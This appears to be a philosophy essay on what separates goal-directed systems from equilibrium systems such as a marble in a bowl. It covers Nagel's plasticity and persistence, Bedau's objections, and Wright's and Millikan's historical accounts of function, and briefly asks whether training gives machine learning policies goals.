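# Selection history as the difference between goal-directed and equilibrium-seeking systems

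## What functions, goals and equilibrium states are

A goal-directed system's behaviour aims at some end, as a woodpecker's does when it hunts for grubs. An equilibrium system tends towards a steady state and returns to it after a disturbance, as a pendulum does when it swings to rest after a push. Bedau opens *Goal-directed systems and the good* with these two examples and remarks that people sort such cases easily. It is harder to say what distinguishes them, because the pendulum also reaches one particular state from many starting points and returns to it when disturbed. One proposal is that a system has goals if some process in its past kept or copied its dispositions because of their effects. The pendulum has no such history. The proposal developed in the philosophy of biology, where the process is natural selection. It is also relevant to machine learning, since training repeatedly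 changes a system according to the results of what the system does.

Teleology is the study of ends, goals and functions. Many scientists have distrusted it, partly because teleological explanations seem to run backwards in time. If the heart beats in order to circulate the blood, a later event (the circulation) appears to explain an earlier one (the beat). Tugby, in *Teleology*, answers that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the explanation cannot depend on a future event. It has to depend on something that already exists, and the main theories differ over what that is.

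### Functions and goals

A thing's function is what it is for, not everything it does. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise that helps doctors, but nobody thinks that is its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most philosophers want a theory of function to distinguish functions from accidental usefulness, such as the nose's usefulness for supporting glasses, and to allow for malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump properly still has the function of pumping, which is why doctors call it defective.

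A goal is what the behaviour of a whole system aims at. For example, a homing torpedo's goal is to reach the ship. The philosopher Larry Wright, whose work in the 1970s started much of the later debate, called goal-directedness a predicate of behaviour, meaning that calling the torpedo goal-directed describes how it moves. A chair has a function even though it does not behave. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) similarly points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

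When a thing does behave, the function and goal of its behaviour are often the same effect. If a bird dances to attract mates, one can call attracting mates the dance's function or its goal, and Okasha finds almost no difference in meaning between the two claims. Wright thought, though, that a behaviour's function and goal could differ. The terms also differ grammatically, because the goal of a behaviour can be attributed to the animal too. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions do not generally transfer in this way. It would be odd to say that a stag's function is to pump blood because that is its heart's function.

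The distinction between functions and goals matters here because most theories that appeal to past selection are theories of function. Even if such a theory is right about hearts, it takes a further argument to show that the same kind of history gives a whole system a goal. Some philosophers also explain functions by goals. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who wrote on the subject from the 1950s to the 1970s, held that a part has a function when it contributes to some goal of the system that contains it, and Tugby defends a theory of this type. Such theories need an account of goals that does not rely on functions.

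### Plasticity and persistence

Nagel's own account of goals uses two features of behaviour, plasticity and persistence. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to an end state if the system can reach that state from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, correct its course when an internal or external disturbance threatens to keep it from that state.

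The standard example, which Bedau and Okasha both take from Nagel, is the regulation of water in mammalian blood at about 90%. In Bedau's description, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, the concentration starts to rise, so the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less. When the animal sweats, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more. Each organ responds to the concentration in the blood, not directly to the other organ, and their combined effect keeps the concentration near 90% unless the system breaks down. The behaviour is plastic because the blood can return to 90% from above or below, and persistent because the two rates change to offset disturbances.

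Nagel also gave a more formal version, which Tugby sets out. Suppose a system *S* is in a state *G*, and a variable describes the state of each of its parts. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the others stayed the same. *S* is "directively organized" towards *G* if, whenever a primary variation occurs, the states of its parts change so that *S* is later still in *G* or returning to it. In the mammal, *G* is blood with about 90% water. If the kidneys sped up and nothing else changed, the blood would become too concentrated. But the drop in water slows the kidneys again and makes the muscles release more water. Adding a variable for the environment allows the account to include drinking and hot weather.

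Nagel's definition makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, which he accepted, because one system can compensate for a wider range of variations than another. It also lets an observer test for a goal without knowing how the system works inside. The observer can block one route to the supposed end state, or start the system from somewhere unusual, and see whether it still gets there. Nagel wanted the definition to use no notion of purpose or aim, so that talk of goals would become a convenient shorthand for facts about causes.

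Equilibrium systems also pass this test. Their steady state need not be a state of rest; a pendulum without friction, for example, settles into regular swinging. Some equilibrium systems are clearly goal-directed, such as the one that regulates water in the blood, but others are not. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is both plastic and persistent without being goal-directed, and Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding it the equilibrium problem.

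### Present organisation or past history

Accounts of what makes a system goal-directed are based either on its present organisation, meaning how its parts work together, or on its past.

The modern form of the organisational answer comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned the idea into a short and very influential paper.

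Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and illustrate the definition with examples. A roulette wheel has no purpose because its makers built it to behave at random. A clock's makers built it for a use, but its orderly movement is not purposeful because it tends towards no final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at nothing. In a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, they hold, the purpose is intrinsic to the machine. On this view, the designers' intentions are not enough to make a machine's behaviour purposeful, since the clock would then qualify too.

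The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its error at each moment, which is its distance from the target, controls what it does next, and signals from the target restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour under this kind of control. This excludes some purposeful behaviour, such as a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for new signals to correct once it has begun. Feedback can also fail. A machine that follows a moving light may swing too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side, swing back further still and end in growing oscillations that miss the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water to the mouth, and from this comparison Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control such feedback. They explain these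 behaviours without mentioning where the machine or the patient came from.

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Nagel developed the approach in the 1950s. Okasha recounts how Nagel later contrasted it with two rivals. The intentional view takes the central case of a goal to be an agent with a mental representation of what it wants. Nagel asked what in a tadpole could resemble a desire to become a frog. On the program view, which belongs to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint that the program encodes. Nagel objected that the knee reflex runs on such a program but has no goal, and that nobody can see the program, so people must judge a process to be goal-directed by something else. Okasha finds the second objection weak because it confuses how we tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. His reply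 also helps accounts that appeal to history, since a swallow's evolutionary past might give its migration a goal even though a birdwatcher can't see that past.

Explicit cybernetic theories have since lost favour, but the organisational answer has successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a current family of theories in which a part has a function when it helps maintain the whole system and the system in turn maintains the part. On this view, the heart has a function because the blood it pumps feeds both the rest of the body and the heart's own cells.

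Supporters of the cybernetic approach used natural selection to explain how organisms came to contain feedback systems, much as one might explain how a torpedo came to exist by describing a factory. The historical account goes further and makes the past part of what it is to have a function or a goal. In the theories of function that Wright developed in the 1970s and Ruth Millikan in the 1980s, functions depend on histories in which a thing is there because of what it, or earlier things of its kind, did. The advantage of this account is easiest to see with defects. Imagine a diseased animal whose organs hold its blood steadily at 80% water and correct every departure from that level. If plasticity and persistence are the only test, 80% is the goal and the animal is doing well. A historical theorist can say that the organs are there because they used to keep the blood near 90%, and that something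 has gone wrong. The drawback is that two systems could match in every present respect and still have different goals because their pasts differ.

### What training does

Most of the trained systems in the later cases are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula, which are set by training. In supervised learning, each training input comes with the correct output, and the loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. Gradient descent calculates the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this with further examples, often many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct output. The system acts and receives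 a reward, which is a number such as the points in a video game, and training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The system's actions also affect its later inputs. Turning left in a game brings up a different screen from turning right, whereas a guess about one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. A policy is a trained system's mapping from what it observes to what it does. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and the policy then runs without any loss or reward.

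A policy that steers around obstacles to reach a coin may therefore be plastic and persistent now, whatever its past, and it also has a past in which rewards changed its weights. Whether that past matters to its having a goal depends on three questions. Does a history of selection distinguish systems with goals from those that merely settle into a steady state? If so, does training supply the right kind of history, and which of a policy's many effects does it select for? Does that history give the trained model a goal, or does the goal belong to the people who chose the reward?

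## A marble in a bowl and the problem it poses

If someone places a marble on the side of a smooth, round bowl and lets go, it rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom after a number of swings. Let *x* be its distance from the bottom, positive on one side and negative on the other. Near the bottom, gravity and the slope of the bowl together push the marble back with a force roughly proportional to this distance:

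F = −kx

The minus sign means the force always points towards the bottom, and the constant *k* is larger in a more sharply curved bowl. Friction adds a second force, −cv, which opposes the marble's velocity *v*.

With these two forces, the marble's behaviour is both plastic and persistent. Its energy is ½mv² + ½kx², where *m* is its mass. The first term is the energy of its motion and the second comes from its height above the bottom. Friction removes energy whenever the marble moves, and the marble can only stay still where F is zero, which is at x = 0. So it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. If someone flicks it, friction removes the added energy and the marble returns. For a bowl with a radius of 10 cm, k/m is about 100 per second squared. If c/m is 1 per second, the swings shrink by half about every 1.4 seconds, and a marble that starts 3 cm from the bottom is within a quarter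 of a millimetre of it after ten seconds.

The marble returns to the bottom only within limits. A hard enough flick sends it over the rim, and a steady draught with force *f* holds it *f/k* from the bottom while the draught lasts. But Nagel's definition requires correction only within limits, and a mammal has limits too, since it can't keep its blood at 90% water if it never drinks.

The equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes the marble but still includes the mammal's kidneys and muscles. Bedau rejects the quick answer that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state, because this would make the existence of goals depend on the existence of humans. There are surely undiscovered species that have goals even though nobody takes an interest in them. And caring a great deal about where the marble ends up doesn't give it a goal.

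### Nagel's extra conditions

A more promising idea is that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals. Nagel developed this idea by requiring, in addition to plasticity and persistence, that independent variables govern the system's behaviour. Two variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. The marble's position and restoring force are not independent, because at x = 2 the force can only be −2k. Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau goes through the possibilities.

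On the simplest reading, the system needs at least two independent variables of any kind. An ideal pendulum doesn't meet this condition. But suppose the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature. Gravity and temperature now both affect the swing, and neither determines the other. Or suppose the pendulum hangs beneath a balloon, and changes in air pressure move the balloon up and down, which slightly varies the pull of gravity on the bob. Both pendulums meet the condition, but neither seems more goal-directed than the ideal one. These examples are artificial, but most real pendulums also meet the condition because of air resistance or wear, and so does a marble in a bowl floating on a pond.

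Two independent restoring forces don't make a system goal-directed. Requiring them would distinguish the mammal, whose kidneys and muscles both restore the concentration, from the rubber and balloon pendulums, where only gravity brings the bob back. But Bedau describes a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back to its resting place, yet adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal.

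Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well as independent would exclude the mammal along with the magnetic pendulum. Gravity and magnetism don't work together, but a mammal's kidneys and muscles are no better coordinated, since they don't respond directly to each other. The condition therefore fails on the example Nagel used to explain what a goal-directed system is.

The next two conditions concern the relation between the forces that deflect a system and the forces that restore it. Requiring the two to be independent excludes pendulums, because the force that returns the bob balances the force that displaced it. But the philosopher Andrew Woodfield pointed out that systems with goals also balance disturbances in this way. When a mammal drinks, its kidneys speed up by about as much as the extra water requires. Persistence is this kind of balance, so the requirement also excludes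 nearly everything the theory was meant to include.

Nagel replied that the variables must be independent apart from the balance the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device with two weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The link between them comes from the machine's design, and Nagel held that the engine would not count as goal-directed if the link were a law of nature.

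Bedau answers that if the bowl is broken, a marble on the fragments no longer rolls back to where the bottom was, so the balance between deflecting and restoring forces also came from the way that system was built. The marble's equation, F = −kx, shows the same dependence. For a small marble in a round bowl with radius *r*, k is about mg/r, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A flatter bowl has a larger *r* and therefore a smaller k, and on a level table k is zero. The equation therefore depends on the particular bowl, just as the link between arms and speed depends on the particular engine.

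The marble also causes trouble for Mayr, whose program view excludes it. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts that Mayr called behaviour like the marble's "teleomatic", meaning governed by natural laws alone. But natural laws return a marble to a particular place only in combination with the shape of the bowl. Mayr could say that a shape isn't a program, but then the whole distinction depends on what counts as a program.

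The last proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces not be simple and direct. Bedau replies with a contraption. He combines the balloon, the rubber band and the steel bob, hangs the resulting pendulum from the bob of a second one, and encloses everything in a chamber without gravity. An electromagnet powered by a waterfall far outside the chamber pulls on the bob. The temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection between deflection and return is now neither simple nor direct, and one could make it even more complicated, but the contraption still doesn't seem to have a goal.

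The shattered bowl is decisive against Nagel's reply as he stated it, but the contraption is a weaker counterexample because most of its complications do nothing to correct a deflection. For example, the traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band whether or not the bob is out of place. In the steam engine, by contrast, a change of speed moves a separate part that controls the supply of steam. A defender of Nagel could require this kind of mechanism. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on feedback loops fail for similar reasons, but he doesn't go through them.

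Some natural processes would test such a requirement. Over very long periods, a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the climate again. If this is feedback without a goal, the requirement fails. But Tugby thinks the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed, so even this example is disputed.

### A landscape with two dips

It might seem easier to show that the marble isn't aiming at anything by giving it a better and a worse place to stop. Suppose that it rolls along a track whose height at each point *x* is proportional to

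U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x

The track has two dips. The right one, near x = 0.96, has a height of about −0.71. The left one, near x = −1.04, is deeper, at about −1.31. A hump between them, near x = 0.08, has a height of about 0.01.

The force on the marble is the negative of the slope, −(4x³ − 4x + 0.3). At x = 0.5 this is 1.2, so a marble that starts there at rest rolls to the right. It starts at a height of about −0.29, below the top of the hump, and friction only takes energy away, so it can't cross to the deeper dip and settles in the shallow one near 0.96. If someone knocks it, it returns there unless the knock gives it at least enough energy to climb the hump, about 0.72 in these units.

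The marble's motion depends on the slope where it is. Someone could dig the left-hand dip ten times deeper, or fill it in, and a marble that started from 0.5 would follow the same path. So the marble is not plastic with respect to the lowest point on the track, and nobody who watched it start from several points would say it was aiming for the lowest one. Gradient descent, which people often compare to a ball rolling downhill, similarly depends on the local slope.

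But this doesn't solve the equilibrium problem, because one can instead describe the end state as rest in a local minimum, a point lower than everything close to it. The marble reaches a local minimum from any starting point unless it balances exactly on the hump. It also returns to one, though not necessarily the same one, after any knock that leaves it on the track. With respect to that end state, the marble is as plastic and persistent as it was in the bowl.

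Dependence on local conditions does not separate marbles from things with goals either. A bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar may stop at the nearer and poorer of two patches, and biologists still describe it as seeking food. The marble example does show how much depends on the description of the end state. A single run from x = 0.5 fits both "the right-hand dip" and "a local minimum". A second run from x = 0.05, just to the left of the hump, ends in the left-hand dip and rules out the first description. More runs can rule out more descriptions, but some description will always fit a system that settles down.

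### Accepting the marble in a low degree

Since the marble is so hard to exclude, some writers accept it as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, hold that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed "to some degree". On their account, which they call field theory, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, or field, that guides it. For the marble, the field is gravity. For a homing torpedo, it is the sound of a ship, which spreads widely enough through the water that the torpedo can start from many places and find its way again after a current pushes it aside. A dung beetle rolling its ball of dung away from rivals at night uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line.

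The degree depends mainly on how many levels of guidance are nested. The marble has one level, since it is a solid object in a gravitational field and no part of it guides another. A bacterium has a little more, because the food gradient guides it and structures inside it guide smaller ones. The beetle has many levels, as well as many such systems side by side, including those for steering around obstacles, detecting smells and controlling its growth and physiology. McShea and Babcock think that a continuous scale would help scientists study how the simple cases led to the complex ones when life began. They add that anyone who confines goals to living things has to explain why goals appeared at exactly the moment life did.

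This view easily accommodates Bedau's pendulums, since each magnet or extra level may raise the degree of goal-directedness a little. The objection is that the view includes too much. Nagel himself worried that if every equilibrium system had a goal, the concept would apply to nearly all processes and would no longer distinguish anything. McShea and Babcock can reply that a scale still distinguishes beetles from marbles, and that some things aren't on the scale at all. A thrown ball deflected by a gust doesn't return to its old path. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, unlike a watch that corrects itself using a signal from a phone.

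The thrown ball is a weaker example than it seems. It doesn't return to its path, but it reaches the ground from many different heights and despite gusts. If "a local minimum" is an acceptable end state for the marble, it is hard to see why "on the ground" isn't one for the ball. Field theory needs a rule for which end states count, or it will include almost everything that loses energy and comes to rest.

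García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, raises a related objection and thinks field theory could address it by distinguishing terminal from targeted processes. He calls a process terminal if it follows the general tendency of physical processes towards greater disorder, as when friction turns the marble's motion into heat. He calls a process targeted if it uses that same tendency to keep away from equilibrium. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there without a supply of energy, whereas a mammal has to keep using energy to hold its blood at 90% water. With this distinction, goal-directedness would still come in degrees, but marbles and mammals would also differ in kind.

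Another difficulty appears when one tries to measure the degree by behaviour. Lee and McShea define persistence as

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where *N* is the number of moves that something makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. For plasticity, they measure how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows, and divide 1 by that rate, so that a thing that always goes straight to the goal has a plasticity of 1. They tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria following a chemical that attracts them, and on a person feeling for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The bacteria's persistence was mostly near or below 0.05, and their plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50 depending on where the goal line was. The person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and his plasticity was 0.18.

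A marble in a bowl of thick oil does better than either. It creeps straight to the bottom without overshooting, so every move brings it closer and its path is exactly as long as its starting distance. Both of its scores are therefore 1. Lee and McShea warn against comparing things in such different settings, set no cut-off, and don't claim that the measures can identify goal-directed systems, so the marble doesn't refute them. But because the marble reaches its end state as well as anything could, its low place on the scale must come from its lack of internal structure.

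Even a good scale of goal-directedness would not show when a system is in error. The diseased animal whose organs hold its blood at 80% water may have as many levels of guidance as a healthy one. The scale would measure how goal-directed the animal is, but not whether 80% is the wrong proportion.

### Whether the marble's return is good for anything

Bedau, by contrast, argues that the failed conditions all depend on some quantity, such as the number of forces or the complexity of the connections, when having a goal differs in kind from not having one. He proposes that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor. A marble's return might happen to benefit someone, but it doesn't have to.

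To test this, he adds value to the system without changing its mechanics. In one example, a creature's sense of balance depends on an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the marble-like object stays at the bottom. In another, people put a bowl with a marble in it on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. The forces on the marble are still F = −kx and friction, but the organ and the instrument both have functions, and both belong to systems that have goals.

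An obvious objection is that goal-directed systems also belong to more complicated systems, so complexity might make the difference after all. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. This is a good reply to the claim that any complicated surroundings are enough to make a system goal-directed. But a particular kind of organisation that creatures have and solar systems lack might still matter.

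The example also proves less about goals than about functions. The creature's goal is to balance, and the organ's function is to help it do so. Bedau says only that the organ and the instrument are "at least parts" of goal-directed systems. A reader could accept everything he says about them and still deny that the marble in the organ has a goal of its own.

Another worry is that nature may contain no values for goals to depend on. Bedau uses "good for" to mean promoting the interests of something that can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant. A steady flow of water also keeps a whirlpool going in a bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Some philosophers think that people project all such values onto a world that contains none. Bedau answers that investigation can discover whether a plant is healthy, and that someone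 who thinks values are projections can say the same about goals. The second answer makes goals depend on the people who project them, and he rejected the view based on human interest partly because it made goals depend on humans.

Other cases cast doubt on the claim that a goal-directed system has to produce a benefit. A moth flying into a lamp is a common example of simple goal-directed behaviour, but the flight does the moth no good. Bedau allows in a note that it can be enough for a suitable person to have believed or intended that the behaviour would be valuable. That covers a missile whose success turns out to harm the people who launched it, but nobody intended anything for the moth. Bedau could reply that steering this way is normally good for moths, but he would then need to explain what makes an occasion normal, since harmful flights may be the most common kind for a moth that lives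 among street lamps.

Bedau accepts that value is also not sufficient. Suppose a stone rolls to the bottom of a hollow and happens to block a burrow, keeping a fox from the rabbit inside. The stone's position is good for the rabbit, and the stone rolls back if the rabbit nudges it. But the stone didn't roll there to protect the rabbit, and it would have rolled there even if the burrow had been empty. The instrument is different, because people put the marble in the bowl to learn something from it. If the imaginary creature evolved, something similar may be true of its organ, which would exist because organs like it helped earlier creatures balance. Wright's historical answer begins with this difference in why the thing is there.

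## The heart and the plankton: how past selection explains a present effect

Wright set out his historical answer in a 1973 article, *Functions*. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

(a) X is there because it does Z.

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart meets both conditions with respect to pumping blood. Thumping is also a consequence of the heart's being there, but it isn't why animals have hearts, so it fails condition (a).

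Philosophers in the 1960s had used much longer definitions. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, traces the difference partly to a change in ideas about explanation. Writers such as Carl Hempel had treated an explanation as an argument whose premises make the thing to be explained certain or highly probable. Nobody can deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that it needs circulating blood. Wright required only that an explanation rule out some alternatives or make them less likely, and by that standard a thing's effects can sometimes help explain why it is there.

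Condition (a) also separates functions from lucky benefits. Godfrey-Smith illustrates this with fruit flies, whose body chemistry makes them develop faster in warm places and end up smaller as adults. Larger flies are less likely to dry out. In one Middle Eastern population, the cool places are dry, so the flies grow large where size helps them. Around Puerto Rico, the dry places are warm, so the same chemistry makes the flies small where they need to be large. Godfrey-Smith denies that the chemistry has the function of adjusting size, even in the Middle Eastern flies, because it is an unavoidable result of how a fly's body works and would be there without the benefit.

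Wright used oxygen to show why he needed condition (b). Human blood contains oxygen because oxygen combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it in red blood cells. Condition (a) alone would therefore make combining with haemoglobin the oxygen's function, which Wright thought absurd. The oxygen's function is to supply energy through chemical reactions. Supplying energy is a result of the oxygen's being in the blood, as condition (b) requires, while combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen comes to be there. Supplying energy also meets condition (a), through a longer history, since animals have lungs and haemoglobin because their ancestors got energy from oxygen. One could object that an oxygen molecule dissolves in the blood before it reaches any haemoglobin, so even the combining is a result of its being there. The example works better if it concerns the large amount of oxygen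 that blood carries, very little of which would be present without haemoglobin.

Wright intended "because" to cover both conscious choice and natural selection. Someone keeps a torch by the bed because they know it gives light in a power cut. Animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed. A later event doesn't cause an earlier one in either case. But Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, point out that a particular heart can't owe its existence to its own pumping, because it had to exist before it could pump. To make causal sense of condition (a), they distinguish an individual heart from hearts as a type. An individual heart exists because earlier hearts of its type pumped blood.

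Wright himself denied that "because X does Z" reduces to "because things like X have done Z in the past". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause something else to be the case now. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, replies on Wright's behalf that "hearts tend to pump blood" is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can play a part in causal explanations. This helps with conscious design, because an engineer can work out what a pump would do before anyone builds one. In natural selection, though, a tendency affects later generations only once an ancestor's organ has exercised it.

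### Behaviour for the sake of an end

Wright analysed goal-directed behaviour separately, in his 1972 article *Explanation and Teleology* and his 1976 book *Teleological Explanations*. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

(i) B has a tendency to produce G.

(ii) S does B because of that tendency.

A woodpecker's pecking tends to produce grubs. On this analysis, the pecking is directed at grubs if the bird pecks because of that tendency. Wright called this consequence etiology, meaning a causal history in which something is there, or happens, because of what it brings about. The pecking need only tend to produce grubs, since a woodpecker may peck all morning and find nothing. Wright also used "tends to bring about" to stand for related phrases, such as "is required to bring about G" and "is the type of thing that brings about G".

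Wright thought that people describe animals as having goals by metaphorical extension from deliberate human action, and that the two share a consequence etiology. The philosopher Lowell Nissen rejects this view in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (1983). His first objection is that intentional human action doesn't have a consequence etiology, so the metaphor can't extend one to animals. For example, a man might walk to the fridge for milk when there is none. He goes because he believes there is milk, whether or not going tends to get him any. Wright could reply that people usually hold such beliefs because fridges have contained milk before, so the tendency still explains the walk indirectly. This reply is weaker when a person acts on a belief that never had any basis.

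Nissen also argues that the analysis doesn't remove the threat of backwards causation for nonhuman behaviour. If a woodpecker has no beliefs about grubs, it is unclear how the grubs it will find could explain why it pecks now. Past selection offers an answer, but Wright didn't include it in the formula. A third objection is that Wright assumes, against the evidence, that people no longer refer to purpose when they extend the metaphor. Someone who describes the woodpecker as pecking to get grubs may really mean that it has a purpose.

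The last objection concerns behaviour that has no tendency to achieve its goal and isn't necessary for achieving it. For example, a man might draw a circle in the sand in order to bring back a dead friend, although that is impossible. To avoid this objection, an account must allow behaviour to have a goal without any present tendency to reach it.

### The marble and the meaning of "because"

The marble's rolling tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, so it meets condition (i). But it fails condition (ii), because that tendency doesn't explain why the marble rolls. The marble rolls because gravity pulls it along the slope. The slope is part of the bowl's shape, which also explains why the rolling tends to end at the bottom. Similarly, a falling barometer doesn't explain the storm that follows when low pressure is responsible for both.

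If pecking had never produced grubs, woodpeckers would presumably not peck now, but a marble would still roll down the side of a bowl even if every earlier bowl had contained a ridge that blocked the way to the bottom. Changing only the present case does not reveal this difference. Gluing a ridge inside one bowl, between the marble and the bottom, means that rolling from that spot no longer tends to end at the bottom, but the marble sets off exactly as before. A woodpecker will likewise peck at a tree from which someone has secretly removed the grubs.

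This verdict depends on reading the "because" in Wright's formula causally. Millikan denies that Wright meant it that way in his account of behaviour. On her reading, Wright lets us say that B occurs because it tends to bring about G whenever what S is disposed to do correlates strongly with what tends to bring about G. She asks how strong the correlation has to be, and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. Cartwright (1986), in *Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation*, reads Wright the opposite way. She takes his "bringing about" to be an ordinary causal process that people can observe and test, and complains that his analysis therefore loses the teleology it was meant to save.

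At every point in the bowl, the marble is disposed to roll towards the bottom, so the correlation is as strong as it could be. If Millikan is right about what Wright meant, Wright's account has the same equilibrium problem as Nagel's. It avoids the problem only if it requires the tendency to help cause the behaviour.

### Millikan's proper functions

Millikan uses the term "proper function" for a function that an item has because of its causal history, not because of what it can do now. Her definition for the simplest cases has three parts.

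Ruth Millikan's account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) starts with copying. She counts one thing as a copy of another in some respect if, roughly, it would have been different in that respect had the original been different. A photocopy passes this test, but two leaves that happen to look alike don't.

Items that go back to the same originals form a family. A child's heart isn't a direct copy of its mother's, since a surgical scar on the mother's heart won't reappear in the child's. The child inherits copies of genes, and its heart develops under their influence. Millikan therefore treats hearts as a family that depends on a more basic family of copied genes.

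Finally, earlier members of the family must have had the effect, partly because of features their successors inherited. Their having had it must also help explain why the present member exists. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to pass on the genes for hearts. Pumping blood is therefore a proper function of a heart today. Millikan adds a second kind, derived proper functions, which items get from whatever produced them.

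A simple calculation shows how an effect can explain why a trait is common. Suppose that one inherited form of heart pumps slightly better than another, so that its owners leave 5% more offspring, and that offspring always inherit their parent's form. If *R* is the ratio of animals with the better form to animals with the worse, then after *n* generations

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

If 1% of the animals have the better form at the start, R₀ is 1/99. The form reaches 99% of the population when the ratio is 99, which takes about 190 generations. If the better heart also makes a deeper thump, the thump spreads just as fast, but the extra 5% comes from the pumping. A silent heart that pumped as well would have spread at the same rate, and an animal whose heart only thumped would have died. Allen and colleagues use the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms for this difference. There is selection *of* hearts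 with deep thumps, but selection *for* better pumping.

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, who prefer to define functions by their likely contribution to future survival, object that this kind of explanation is circular. If a function is by definition an effect that caused a trait to spread, then saying that the trait spread because of its function explains nothing. They are right about that sentence, but the explanation doesn't depend on it. "Hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped blood" describes a cause without using the word "function", and it could have been false.

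Karen Neander's version, published in 1991, is close to Millikan's but refers directly to natural selection. A trait's function is its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection kept earlier instances of the trait. She and Millikan disagree mainly about what such a definition does. A standard objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the 17th century, without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is meant to explain what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. People could likewise recognise water long before they knew its chemical formula. Neander, however, wants to analyse the concept that present-day biologists use. In Allen and colleagues' summary, she replies that Harvey could identify a function correctly even if his grounds were faulty.

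Philosophers also disagree about how much of the past should count. Koons objects that on Millikan's account a trait can never lose a function, so the sightless eyes of cave fish would still be for seeing. Godfrey-Smith avoids this problem by counting only the effects that explain why selection has recently kept a trait. If the fish have lived in darkness for long enough, seeing no longer explains why they have eyes. This gives a better answer about the fish but leaves "recently" vague.

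### Why a broken heart still has a function

A thing's proper function depends on what earlier items did, so it can have a function that it can't perform. A diseased heart that can't pump is still descended from hearts that pumped, and it exists because they did. The same reasoning explains how kidneys can be failing even when they hold an animal's blood steadily at 80% water.

Millikan thinks that accounts based on present capacities can't explain this. Her main example is the philosopher Robert Cummins's account, which defines a part's function as whatever it does that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. On this account, the function of clouds in the water cycle is to produce rain. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as* rain producers but denies that they have a purpose. A heart that can't pump doesn't function as a pump, but pumping is still its purpose.

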